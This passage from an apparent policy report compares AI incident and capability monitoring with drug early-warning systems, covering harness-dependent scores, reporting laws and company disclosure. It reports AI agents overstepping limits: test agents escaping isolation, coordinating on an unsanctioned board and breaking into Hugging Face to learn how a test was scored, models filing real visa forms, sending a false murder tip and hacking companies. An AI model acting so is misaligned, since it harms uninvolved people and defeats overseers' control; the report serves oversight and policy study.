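Suppose the harm rate halves, while use triples and journalists pay more attention. Total harm rises by half because of the extra use, so the lower rate is no reason to worry less.

For an early warning system, missing a real rise in the harm rate is worse than seeing a false one. Suppose use stays at 10 million in the second year, the harm rate doubles to 40 per million and the share reported halves to 7.5 per cent. Harms rise from 200 to 400, but the database still receives 30 reports, so nothing appears to have changed.

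Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities in a real case. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. They searched both monitors, then made their own estimates from user numbers and figures OpenAI published.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
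| Individual cases left in AIM after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

On these estimates, harmful responses rose about 1.7-fold while the relevant conversations tripled, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. AIM's raw entries, by contrast, rose almost tenfold. The estimates are rough, since they assume OpenAI's figures also apply to other companies' chatbots, but they show how far a count of news stories can differ from the underlying trend.

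The paper sorts such results into four categories, according to how exposure (the opportunities for harm) and harm per exposure are changing:

- **Escalating:** harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is growing or steady.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is growing, but harm per exposure is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is shrinking, but harm per exposure is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or shrinking.

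The method labels a case "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too weak. It labelled the chatbot case "mitigating", but after allowing for uncertainty, it gave that label a weight of only 58.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

The method works much less well for deliberate harm. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. Cyberattacks are among the dangers that an early warning system for frontier AI would most need to track. The method can help assess known dangers, but the paper accepts that it will not identify new ways of causing harm, which would have to be detected by other means.

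### A test against California's records

Researchers can rarely check an incident database against a complete record. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test what the AI Incident Database could reveal on its own.

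Their approach comes from epidemic monitoring, where officials have to act on incomplete case counts. It places each type of AI incident in one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which does not prove that there were none.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: cases grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: cases settle at a high level.
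5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but controls reduce their number and severity.
6. Rare and mitigated: cases are few and mild because controls work.

The researchers assigned a phase to each month from January 2019 to February 2025, once from the AIID and once from the DMV records. The two agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

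κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the database contained almost no information about the official phase. Allowing for late news reports hardly helped. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, although its dates span only 74, so the exact figures need some caution.)

Much of the disagreement arose because the AIID had no incidents in 54 per cent of the months, while the DMV received at least one collision report in every month. The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, and the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. With so few cases, a monthly comparison is a hard test, and the two sources might have agreed better over longer periods. Many collisions may also have been too minor for journalists to report. Even so, a month with few or no incidents in the AIID was not evidence that there had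 been few collisions.

Reading the reports worked better than analysing them statistically. From the AIID alone, Abraham and colleagues identified the arrival of the driverless-car company Waymo, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They judged that these events matched two of the most important changes in the DMV data. But they made this judgement themselves after analysing the official records, so it illustrates what an expert panel might do but doesn't show that one would succeed.

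Their other case, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), has no official record to check against. The researchers adjusted the counts from 296 incidents for media attention, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake software, measured by its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted figures jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared when the researchers changed the model's settings.

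The researchers found this apparent year of early warning in data that ran to September 2025, and they did not show that anyone could have recognised the change in 2022. GitHub popularity is also a poor guide to how many deepfakes people make. The six-phase rules labelled the latest period "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because no outside action had been shown to reduce the problem in a lasting way. That choice was a matter of judgement, and the two labels would point a government towards quite different policies.

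### Drug seizures are biased too

A defender of the AI monitors could reply that drug statistics have the same fault. Seizures depend on how much of a drug is circulating, but also on where police search and what laboratories screen for. A customs campaign could double seizures of a drug even as its sales fell. Europe has still run a useful warning system on such data.

The reply is fair about counts, but drug monitors can detect a new substance without a reliable count, because one confirmed sample proves that it is on the market. To judge how serious it is, they combine seizures with test purchases, poisonings, deaths, press reports and laboratory studies. These sources have different weaknesses. For example, test purchases and blood samples from hospital patients don't depend on police effort as seizures do.

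Seized powders and blood samples are both tested in laboratories, so even a system that combines them can miss a drug that many laboratories don't screen for, such as isotonitazene.

Overlapping sources can also help estimate how many incidents all of them missed. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40 per cent of the incidents on the first, so if it includes the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 200. In aviation, at least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were being reported to the US regulator.

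The calculation works only if the lists find their cases independently. The AIID and AIM both rely mainly on the news, so a story that reaches one is more likely to reach the other, and this overlap would make the estimated total too low. Combining them adds much less than combining police seizures with hospital records. AI monitoring needs sources other than the news, such as test results, user complaints and companies' own logs. The most useful figures in the chatbot study, for example, came from OpenAI.

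## Whether an AI capability can be identified like a compound

Premise 2 of the argument for copying the drug system, that there is an identifiable thing to detect, is harder to defend for AI than for drugs. Competent laboratories that analyse the same powder should name the same molecule, but two competent teams can give the same AI model the same test and correctly report scores of 63 and 99 per cent.

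### Six things that decide a score

A compound has a fixed structure. Chemists may need good instruments to confirm it, but a better instrument doesn't turn one molecule into another. A capability depends on the conditions of use as well as on the model, so it is easiest to write as a function:

p = C(M, K, E, T, B, S)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, and the six arguments are:

- M, the exact version of the model
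- K, the task
- E, the elicitation, meaning the prompts and the software that manages the model's memory
- T, the tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code
- B, the computing budget, including how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets
- S, the safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking

Published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show what happens when one argument changes and the others stay roughly the same. OpenAI tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on a newer version of that test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the nonprofit test-maker ARC Prize, gives the puzzle scores.

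| What changed | From | To | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench |
| Task | ExploitBench | A version built from flaws of the previous three months | 100% to 39.0% |
| Elicitation | The standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 | A setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 62.7% to 98.6% |
| Budget | Medium reasoning effort | Maximum reasoning effort | 38.6% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |

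Memorisation may explain part of the drop from 100 to 39 per cent, since the older flaws might have been in the models' training data. OpenAI built the newer version because of this possibility. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, "can exploit software flaws" is too vague a description for a warning.

ARC Prize has tested GPT-6 Astra with tools, but there is no matching pair of scores with and without them. When allowed to write and run its own code, the model built a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

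The number of attempts matters as much as the reasoning time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. This matters in practice because developers count successes differently. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of about fifteen hacking tests. Many give the success rate for a single attempt, but OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as solved if any of 16 attempts works. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but not to one who will be caught after a single failure.

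A model may be able to do things that its safeguards prevent users from getting it to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built with no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't describe the model as released to the public. But the results show what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or by getting around its safeguards.

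A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which no powder does.

Each test therefore measures p at a single point, but an early warning system needs to find the highest p that someone could reach with the skill, money and access they actually have. A successful test gives a lower bound on that number, but a failed test doesn't limit how high it could be, because the next team may write a better prompt or give the model a better tool.

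### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent, the first perfect score. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 per cent, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

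A setup, which testers usually call a harness, is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard setup gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long session.

This difference had already caused an argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. The model scored 7.8 per cent on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each move. OpenAI reran the test with its own memory features and claimed a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.2 per cent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI defended the rerun by arguing that a test always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a common setup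 keeps the comparison fair. Since GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score.

The two sides were answering different questions, and GPT-6 Astra's full results show how much the answers can differ:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
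| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapted setup added about 80 points at low reasoning effort and 36 at maximum effort, so the software's contribution is not a fixed number of points. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal on the standard setup but hardly at all on the adapted one. A little reasoning even did worse than none. More effort did not always cost more either. On the standard setup, the maximum-effort run cost about $26,000, while the medium-effort run cost about $48,000.

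The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the case against the higher figure. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent without the adapted setup, against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol less than two months earlier. The model itself had improved enormously, but the higher score with the setup hid how much room for improvement remained.

If these games measured something dangerous, a warning notice about GPT-6.2 Astra should lead with the 100 per cent figure. OpenAI designed the memory features for use with its models, so a capable customer would probably use them, and a notice that gave only the 70.3 per cent figure would understate what that customer could do.

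The notice should still give the 70.3 per cent, because the standard score is better for following progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks apart, the standard score rose from 62.7 to 70.3 per cent, while the adapted score rose only from 99.9 per cent to the maximum of 100. A government that compared July's 7.8 per cent with November's 100 per cent would be mixing setups and would overestimate how much the model itself had improved.

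### How big a jump was Mythos?

Similar problems arose with a capability that governments do worry about. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Some sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on hacking tests. In June, Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

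To measure skill at exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined the roughly fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead, which was a real jump, though its size was quite uncertain (the 90 per cent confidence interval was three to thirteen months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

The evidence on finding flaws was much harder to interpret. Models already scored close to the maximum on every public test of that skill, so Epoch AI turned to the flaws that companies had recorded. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its Project Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. Both the model and the search budget had changed, and earlier models might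 have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, provided a fairer comparison because they had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One project isn't conclusive, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better identification of serious flaws.

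Part of the public dispute was about which version of Mythos Preview people meant. An early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while the April version that Anthropic's partners received was much stronger. Some of the published tests had used the early version. Drug dealers also sell different products under one name, but a laboratory with a sample of each can tell them apart. People outside an AI company often have to trust the company's label to know which version they are using.

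Small samples added to the uncertainty. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, the April version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. This is strong evidence of a new ability, but it leaves the reliability of that ability uncertain. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

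An early warning notice in April could have reported the exploit results with some confidence. A notice that simply called Mythos a breakthrough in hacking would have implied the same confidence in the much weaker evidence on finding flaws.

### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

A substance either is or isn't isotonitazene, but hacking ability comes in degrees, so a law that imposes duties based on it needs a cut-off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives extra scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. It calls thresholds imperfect but necessary. A threshold sorts risks into two groups even though most risks vary continuously.

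A law that applied to any model scoring above 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would cover GPT-6 Astra on nine of its twelve published results. If the law didn't specify the setup and the reasoning effort, a developer could choose the conditions that gave the result it wanted.

A threshold also doesn't capture changes that stay on one side of it. OpenAI places both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale, so the category shows no change between them. Yet OpenAI called the later model "another significant jump in cyber capabilities" in an announcement that ptd quotes in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (2026).

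The argument for drawing a line anyway is that consequences can change abruptly even when ability grows smoothly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz judged that Mythos was on trend after adjusting for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had reached a frightening level. Epoch AI did not adjust for size, which may be why it placed the model ahead of the trend. A government could accept either assessment and still decide to act at this point.

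Whether a line works depends largely on the measurement behind it. Bommasani and colleagues mention the US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which laboratory tests can check. They suggest three questions to ask of any quantity used for AI:

- **When can anyone determine it?** A developer can estimate the computing power for training in advance, which is one reason why existing laws use it, but has to build the model before testing its abilities.
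- **How hard is it to measure?** Without agreement on method, companies and regulators may argue about the measurement and never reach the risk.
- **Can outsiders verify it?** They can in principle repeat a capability test. If a company alone decides whether a rule covers it, it may conclude that the rule doesn't, as happened widely under an earlier AI rule in New York.

Capability scores do badly on the first question and, for now, on the second. They do better on the third if outsiders can get the same model version and tasks. The report also advises governments to keep the power to replace the measure as well as to move the cut-off. That advice suits AI tests because ExploitBench stopped being useful within months.

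Drug law also requires a judgement of degree, because "severe" risk has no natural boundary. But the committee makes that judgement once for each compound, and afterwards a police laboratory only has to identify the molecule. If a law listed a level of hacking ability, somebody would have to measure every new model against it.

### Weights, mixtures and analogues

A defender of the drug-monitoring approach can answer that a trained AI model is even easier to identify than a molecule. The model is a file of numbers, called weights. A standard program can reduce this file to a short code, called a hash, that will almost certainly change if even one digit in the file does. Two people with copies can compare hashes to tell whether they have the same model.

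Identifying a model by a code computed from its file works well for exact copies, particularly of open-weight models. It works badly for modified versions, because a small amount of extra training changes the code but may leave the dangerous ability intact. Isotonitazene similarly fell outside the UN treaty that covers its close relative. Outsiders also can't use this method on a model that stays on a company's servers, because they have no file to check.

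A compound corresponds more closely to a model's weights than to a capability. A capability is more like the compound's effect on the body, which also depends on circumstances such as the dose, how the person takes it, their tolerance, what else they have taken and whether someone nearby has naloxone. Identifying a drug doesn't reveal how dangerous it is, as the isotonitazene case showed.

A drug sample may also be a mixture rather than a single pure powder, and its strength may be unknown. New drugs in the same family can appear every few months. Chemists can separate a mixture, measure how much of each component it contains, and use what they know about one drug to help identify a related one.

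AI testers have only partial substitutes for chemical identification. They can change one condition at a time, as ARC Prize did, but GPT-6 Astra's results show that this doesn't assign fixed shares of the performance to the model and its software. They can also compare a new model with its predecessor, or with a trend like Epoch AI's, to judge roughly what to expect. To find out whether a model has a specific dangerous ability, they have to run it, because they can't yet infer the ability from the model's weights as the drug committee inferred isotonitazene's effects from its structure.

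People can get more out of an AI model even after its weights are fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose when OpenAI changed how the software handled its memory, without changing the model. People can find new uses for a compound too, but the same dose taken in the same way doesn't become stronger.

Analytical data for a drug become more useful as more laboratories have them, but publishing an AI test can make its scores less meaningful, because developers may train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. ARC Prize therefore keeps the tasks for its official scores private, requires companies not to retain them, and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year, though it accepts that some tasks may leak.

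Conflicting results don't necessarily refute premise 2, since ARC Prize could explain a gap of more than 35 points between scores by naming the setup behind each. The premise holds for a particular version of a model on a particular task, under conditions that the testers have recorded. It doesn't hold for loose descriptions such as "dangerous at hacking", or for skills that nobody can yet measure well, which in June 2026 included finding flaws in source code.

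### What a capability notice would record

A formal notification of a new drug identifies the molecule, but a capability notice would have to give the conditions of the test. ARC Prize's testing policy is a useful starting point. For each model, ARC Prize creates a public file with the model's name, reasoning level and limits on text length. It also labels the setup, declares any tools, reports costs at retail prices, and publishes replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it promises to explain why.

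A notice about a dangerous ability would need some further entries:

| Entry | What to record | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date, with a hash if the weights are public | Two versions of Mythos Preview under one name |
| Task | What counts as success, and whether the model may have seen the material before | 100% on ExploitBench, 39.0% on recent flaws |
| Elicitation | Prompts, setup, and how hard the testers tried to improve them | 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
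| Tools | Everything the model could use, including code it could run | GPT-6 Astra's home-made game solvers |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, actual cost and time, and attempts allowed per task | One success in 16 attempts can count as a pass |
| Safeguards | On, off or partly on | AISI's tests on Zero Energy |
| Result | Successes, failures and the margin of error | Three successes in ten on Cooling Tower |
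| Comparison | Earlier models, and if possible human experts, under the same conditions | The extra spending that accompanied Mythos |
| Tester | Who ran the test, and whether anyone else has repeated it | OpenAI's own rerun of GPT-5.6 Sol |

"Actual cost" matters because spending can exceed a stated limit. ARC Prize's policy caps a single run at $10,000, but its published costs for GPT-6 Astra ranged from about $17,000 to $50,000. ARC Prize also bases each score on a single run. That is reasonable for a small nonprofit with expensive tests, but a public safety decision would need repeated runs.

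A notice with all these details could help attackers as well as defenders, because the prompts that draw out a hacking ability are also instructions for using it. Bommasani and colleagues advise that the public can usually know a model's general risks, but that details of specific weaknesses should go first to those able to fix them. A government could follow this advice by giving the full record to approved testers and the affected companies, and publishing only the model's name, the type of task, the safeguards and the result.

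The notice would also need to specify when to test again, such as after a new version of the model, a new tool, a large fall in the cost of running it, or a better setup for the old version. A chemist can identify a powder conclusively, but a tester whose model fails to break into a network can report only that it failed under those conditions, so somebody has to test again when they change.

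## Who holds the evidence: police seizures and company disclosure

A capability notice would record many details that only the developer reliably knows. Premise 3 of the argument for copying the drug system is that someone can observe a hazard and is willing or required to report it. Police, customs officers, hospitals and laboratories observe drug hazards, and none of them works for the producer. Estonian police, for example, seized isotonitazene without needing anyone's permission. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, produce most of the evidence about their own models. They run the first tests, store the records and decide who else may look.

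Company disclosure allows a warning before release, as with Mythos. But the warning depends on the company, which may lose customers or face lawsuits for giving it and can choose what to leave out.

### Companies searching their own records

Even a developer willing to disclose incidents may not know everything its models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the search missed. Staff found the missing files in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million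 that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

The search was thorough in the end, but the fourth case was found only because an outside organisation was about to see the files. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April an outside tip also led Anthropic to a few contractors who had obtained an access key and were using its models, including Mythos Preview, for unauthorised work. The company closed the gap the same day, but it had been open for several weeks.

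People who can only ask a company questions may learn less than police who can seize evidence. The office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed anything odd in the test environments before 23 July. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, and the office asked again in a follow-up letter.

Governments can also produce evidence. When the UK's AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on 23 October. This is the closest AI monitoring has come to a police seizure, since a public body held the evidence and published it first. But AISI depended on Anthropic for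 a copy of the model without its usual safeguards, whereas police can seize drugs without a dealer's cooperation.

### What the law requires

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 has since come into force, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its models have escaped and broken into other systems. The closest thing to such a requirement is a demand that the White House's Super Intelligence Force made on 9 October 2026.

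| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable public authority | Up to $1 million per violation |
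| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| US federal demand | Any incident involving a company's models, without a definition | Immediately | Those affected and the public; no reporting office named | None stated |

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those it classes as systemic-risk models. Their developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which adds firmer deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

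For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €300 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. The federal demand may have no legal force. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the full statement, which calls notification "not optional" but specifies no consequences for a company that stays silent. The statement refers to an agreement with the leading companies, and the accord that six of them signed in September was voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A few days later the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents to the government, as Hoefer describes.

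For an early warning system, it matters even more what these duties leave out.

| Duty | Unreleased models | Near misses | Capability findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | No | Not as incidents |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only some cases of deception | Not as incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Only some cases of deception | Not as incidents |
| US federal demand | Yes | Unclear | No |

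The EU definition requires actual harm of one of four kinds, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In the German case that The Next Web reported, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki but stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, but OpenAI still filed a report.

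The EU rules on unreleased models are no clearer. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, asked the European Commission whether this covers a model that escapes from a test. The Commission replied that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies legal certainty. The code of practice goes beyond what the Act clearly requires. Its signatories agree to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

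California's law covers unreleased models, but few incidents qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

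A dangerous test result alone doesn't trigger any of these duties. Such results reach governments by slower routes. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Signatories to the EU code send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks before releasing it. In both cases the company writes the report and largely decides which tests to run.

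Drug law requires laboratories to report a new substance whether or not it has hurt anyone. AI incident laws are mostly triggered by harm, so they don't provide the early reports that give drug warning systems their head start.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out the whole attack by itself. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

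The victim noticed the attack and disclosed it first, so the initial alarm did not depend on OpenAI. Outsiders could learn much less about what had happened inside the test. Early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, said the agents were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI then let METR investigate, and both published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

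These details change what the warning should be. A single agent cheating on a test is a problem for one company's test design, whereas hundreds of agents coordinating without permission is a more general danger that other developers would want to check for. Hugging Face could hardly have worked out the agents' motives from its own logs, so the fuller warning depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

It is doubtful whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody was physically injured, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI and that the test was probably not designed to provoke deception. They found it much harder to show that the incident had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.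 They also note that a government may need the details a report is supposed to supply before it can judge whether an incident meets these conditions.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, treats the break-in as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the break-in, because it caused none of the four listed harms. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

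The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This suggests it believes the Act applies, although a court might disagree. Having an official recipient also strengthens voluntary disclosure, because a regulator can demand further information that journalists and researchers can only request.

### Twenty visa forms and a false police tip

The victim noticed in the Hugging Face case, but two of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October went unnoticed for weeks or months. In one, a model filed the batch of visa applications on the real State Department website. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

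| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| When Anthropic detected it | Late September | Late September |
| When Anthropic told the authority | 8 October | 7 October |
| When Anthropic published its report | 9 October | 9 October |

The State Department did not process any of the applications. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). The police learned of it when Anthropic contacted them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

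Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the known cases as having minimal real-world impact. Philadelphia's police chose to identify themselves, whereas this paper doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the account harder for others to check.

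The police criticised the delay. The tip was 81 days old when Anthropic told them about it. The company hadn't known about it for at least 65 of those days, and then took one to two weeks to report it. A law like California's, which sets a deadline that runs from discovery, could have saved only a few days even if it had covered the incident. With isotonitazene, too, there were long delays before the legal deadlines began to run. A duty to search test records promptly would therefore help more than a shorter deadline for reporting the results.

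Anthropic came forward on its own, and it has since switched off live internet access in its internal tests. Fischer and Presta describe slower disclosures by OpenAI and Google. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its own investigation. Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

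In the visa form and police tip incidents, a model exceeded the limits of its task, but filling in a web form is not a new ability. A system designed to collect such incidents could record every one and still miss a capability that a model had shown only in tests.

### Would the rules for medicines fit better?

Regulators already have a system for monitoring the side effects of licensed medicines, whose makers are known and have a legal duty to take part. In the EU, a company must report a suspected serious side effect within 15 days and a less serious one within 90. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the problem, so the rules avoid the circularity that Arnold and Llerena criticise in AI law.

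The duty to report begins before a medicine goes on sale. If a participant in a clinical trial has an unexpected serious reaction that the drug may have caused, the trial's sponsor has 15 days to report it, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Once the medicine is on sale, the company also sends regulators regular reviews of its benefits and risks, and inspectors can examine the company's safety records.

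Regulators then look for reactions that appear unusually often. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of a medicine's reports that mention a reaction with the same share for all other medicines:

PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

Here a is the number of reports that link the medicine to the reaction, n is the total number of reports about that medicine, and c and m are the same figures for all other medicines. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports about a new medicine mention liver damage, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other medicines. The shares are 4 per cent and 1 per cent, so the ratio is 4. That is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove the medicine harms the liver.

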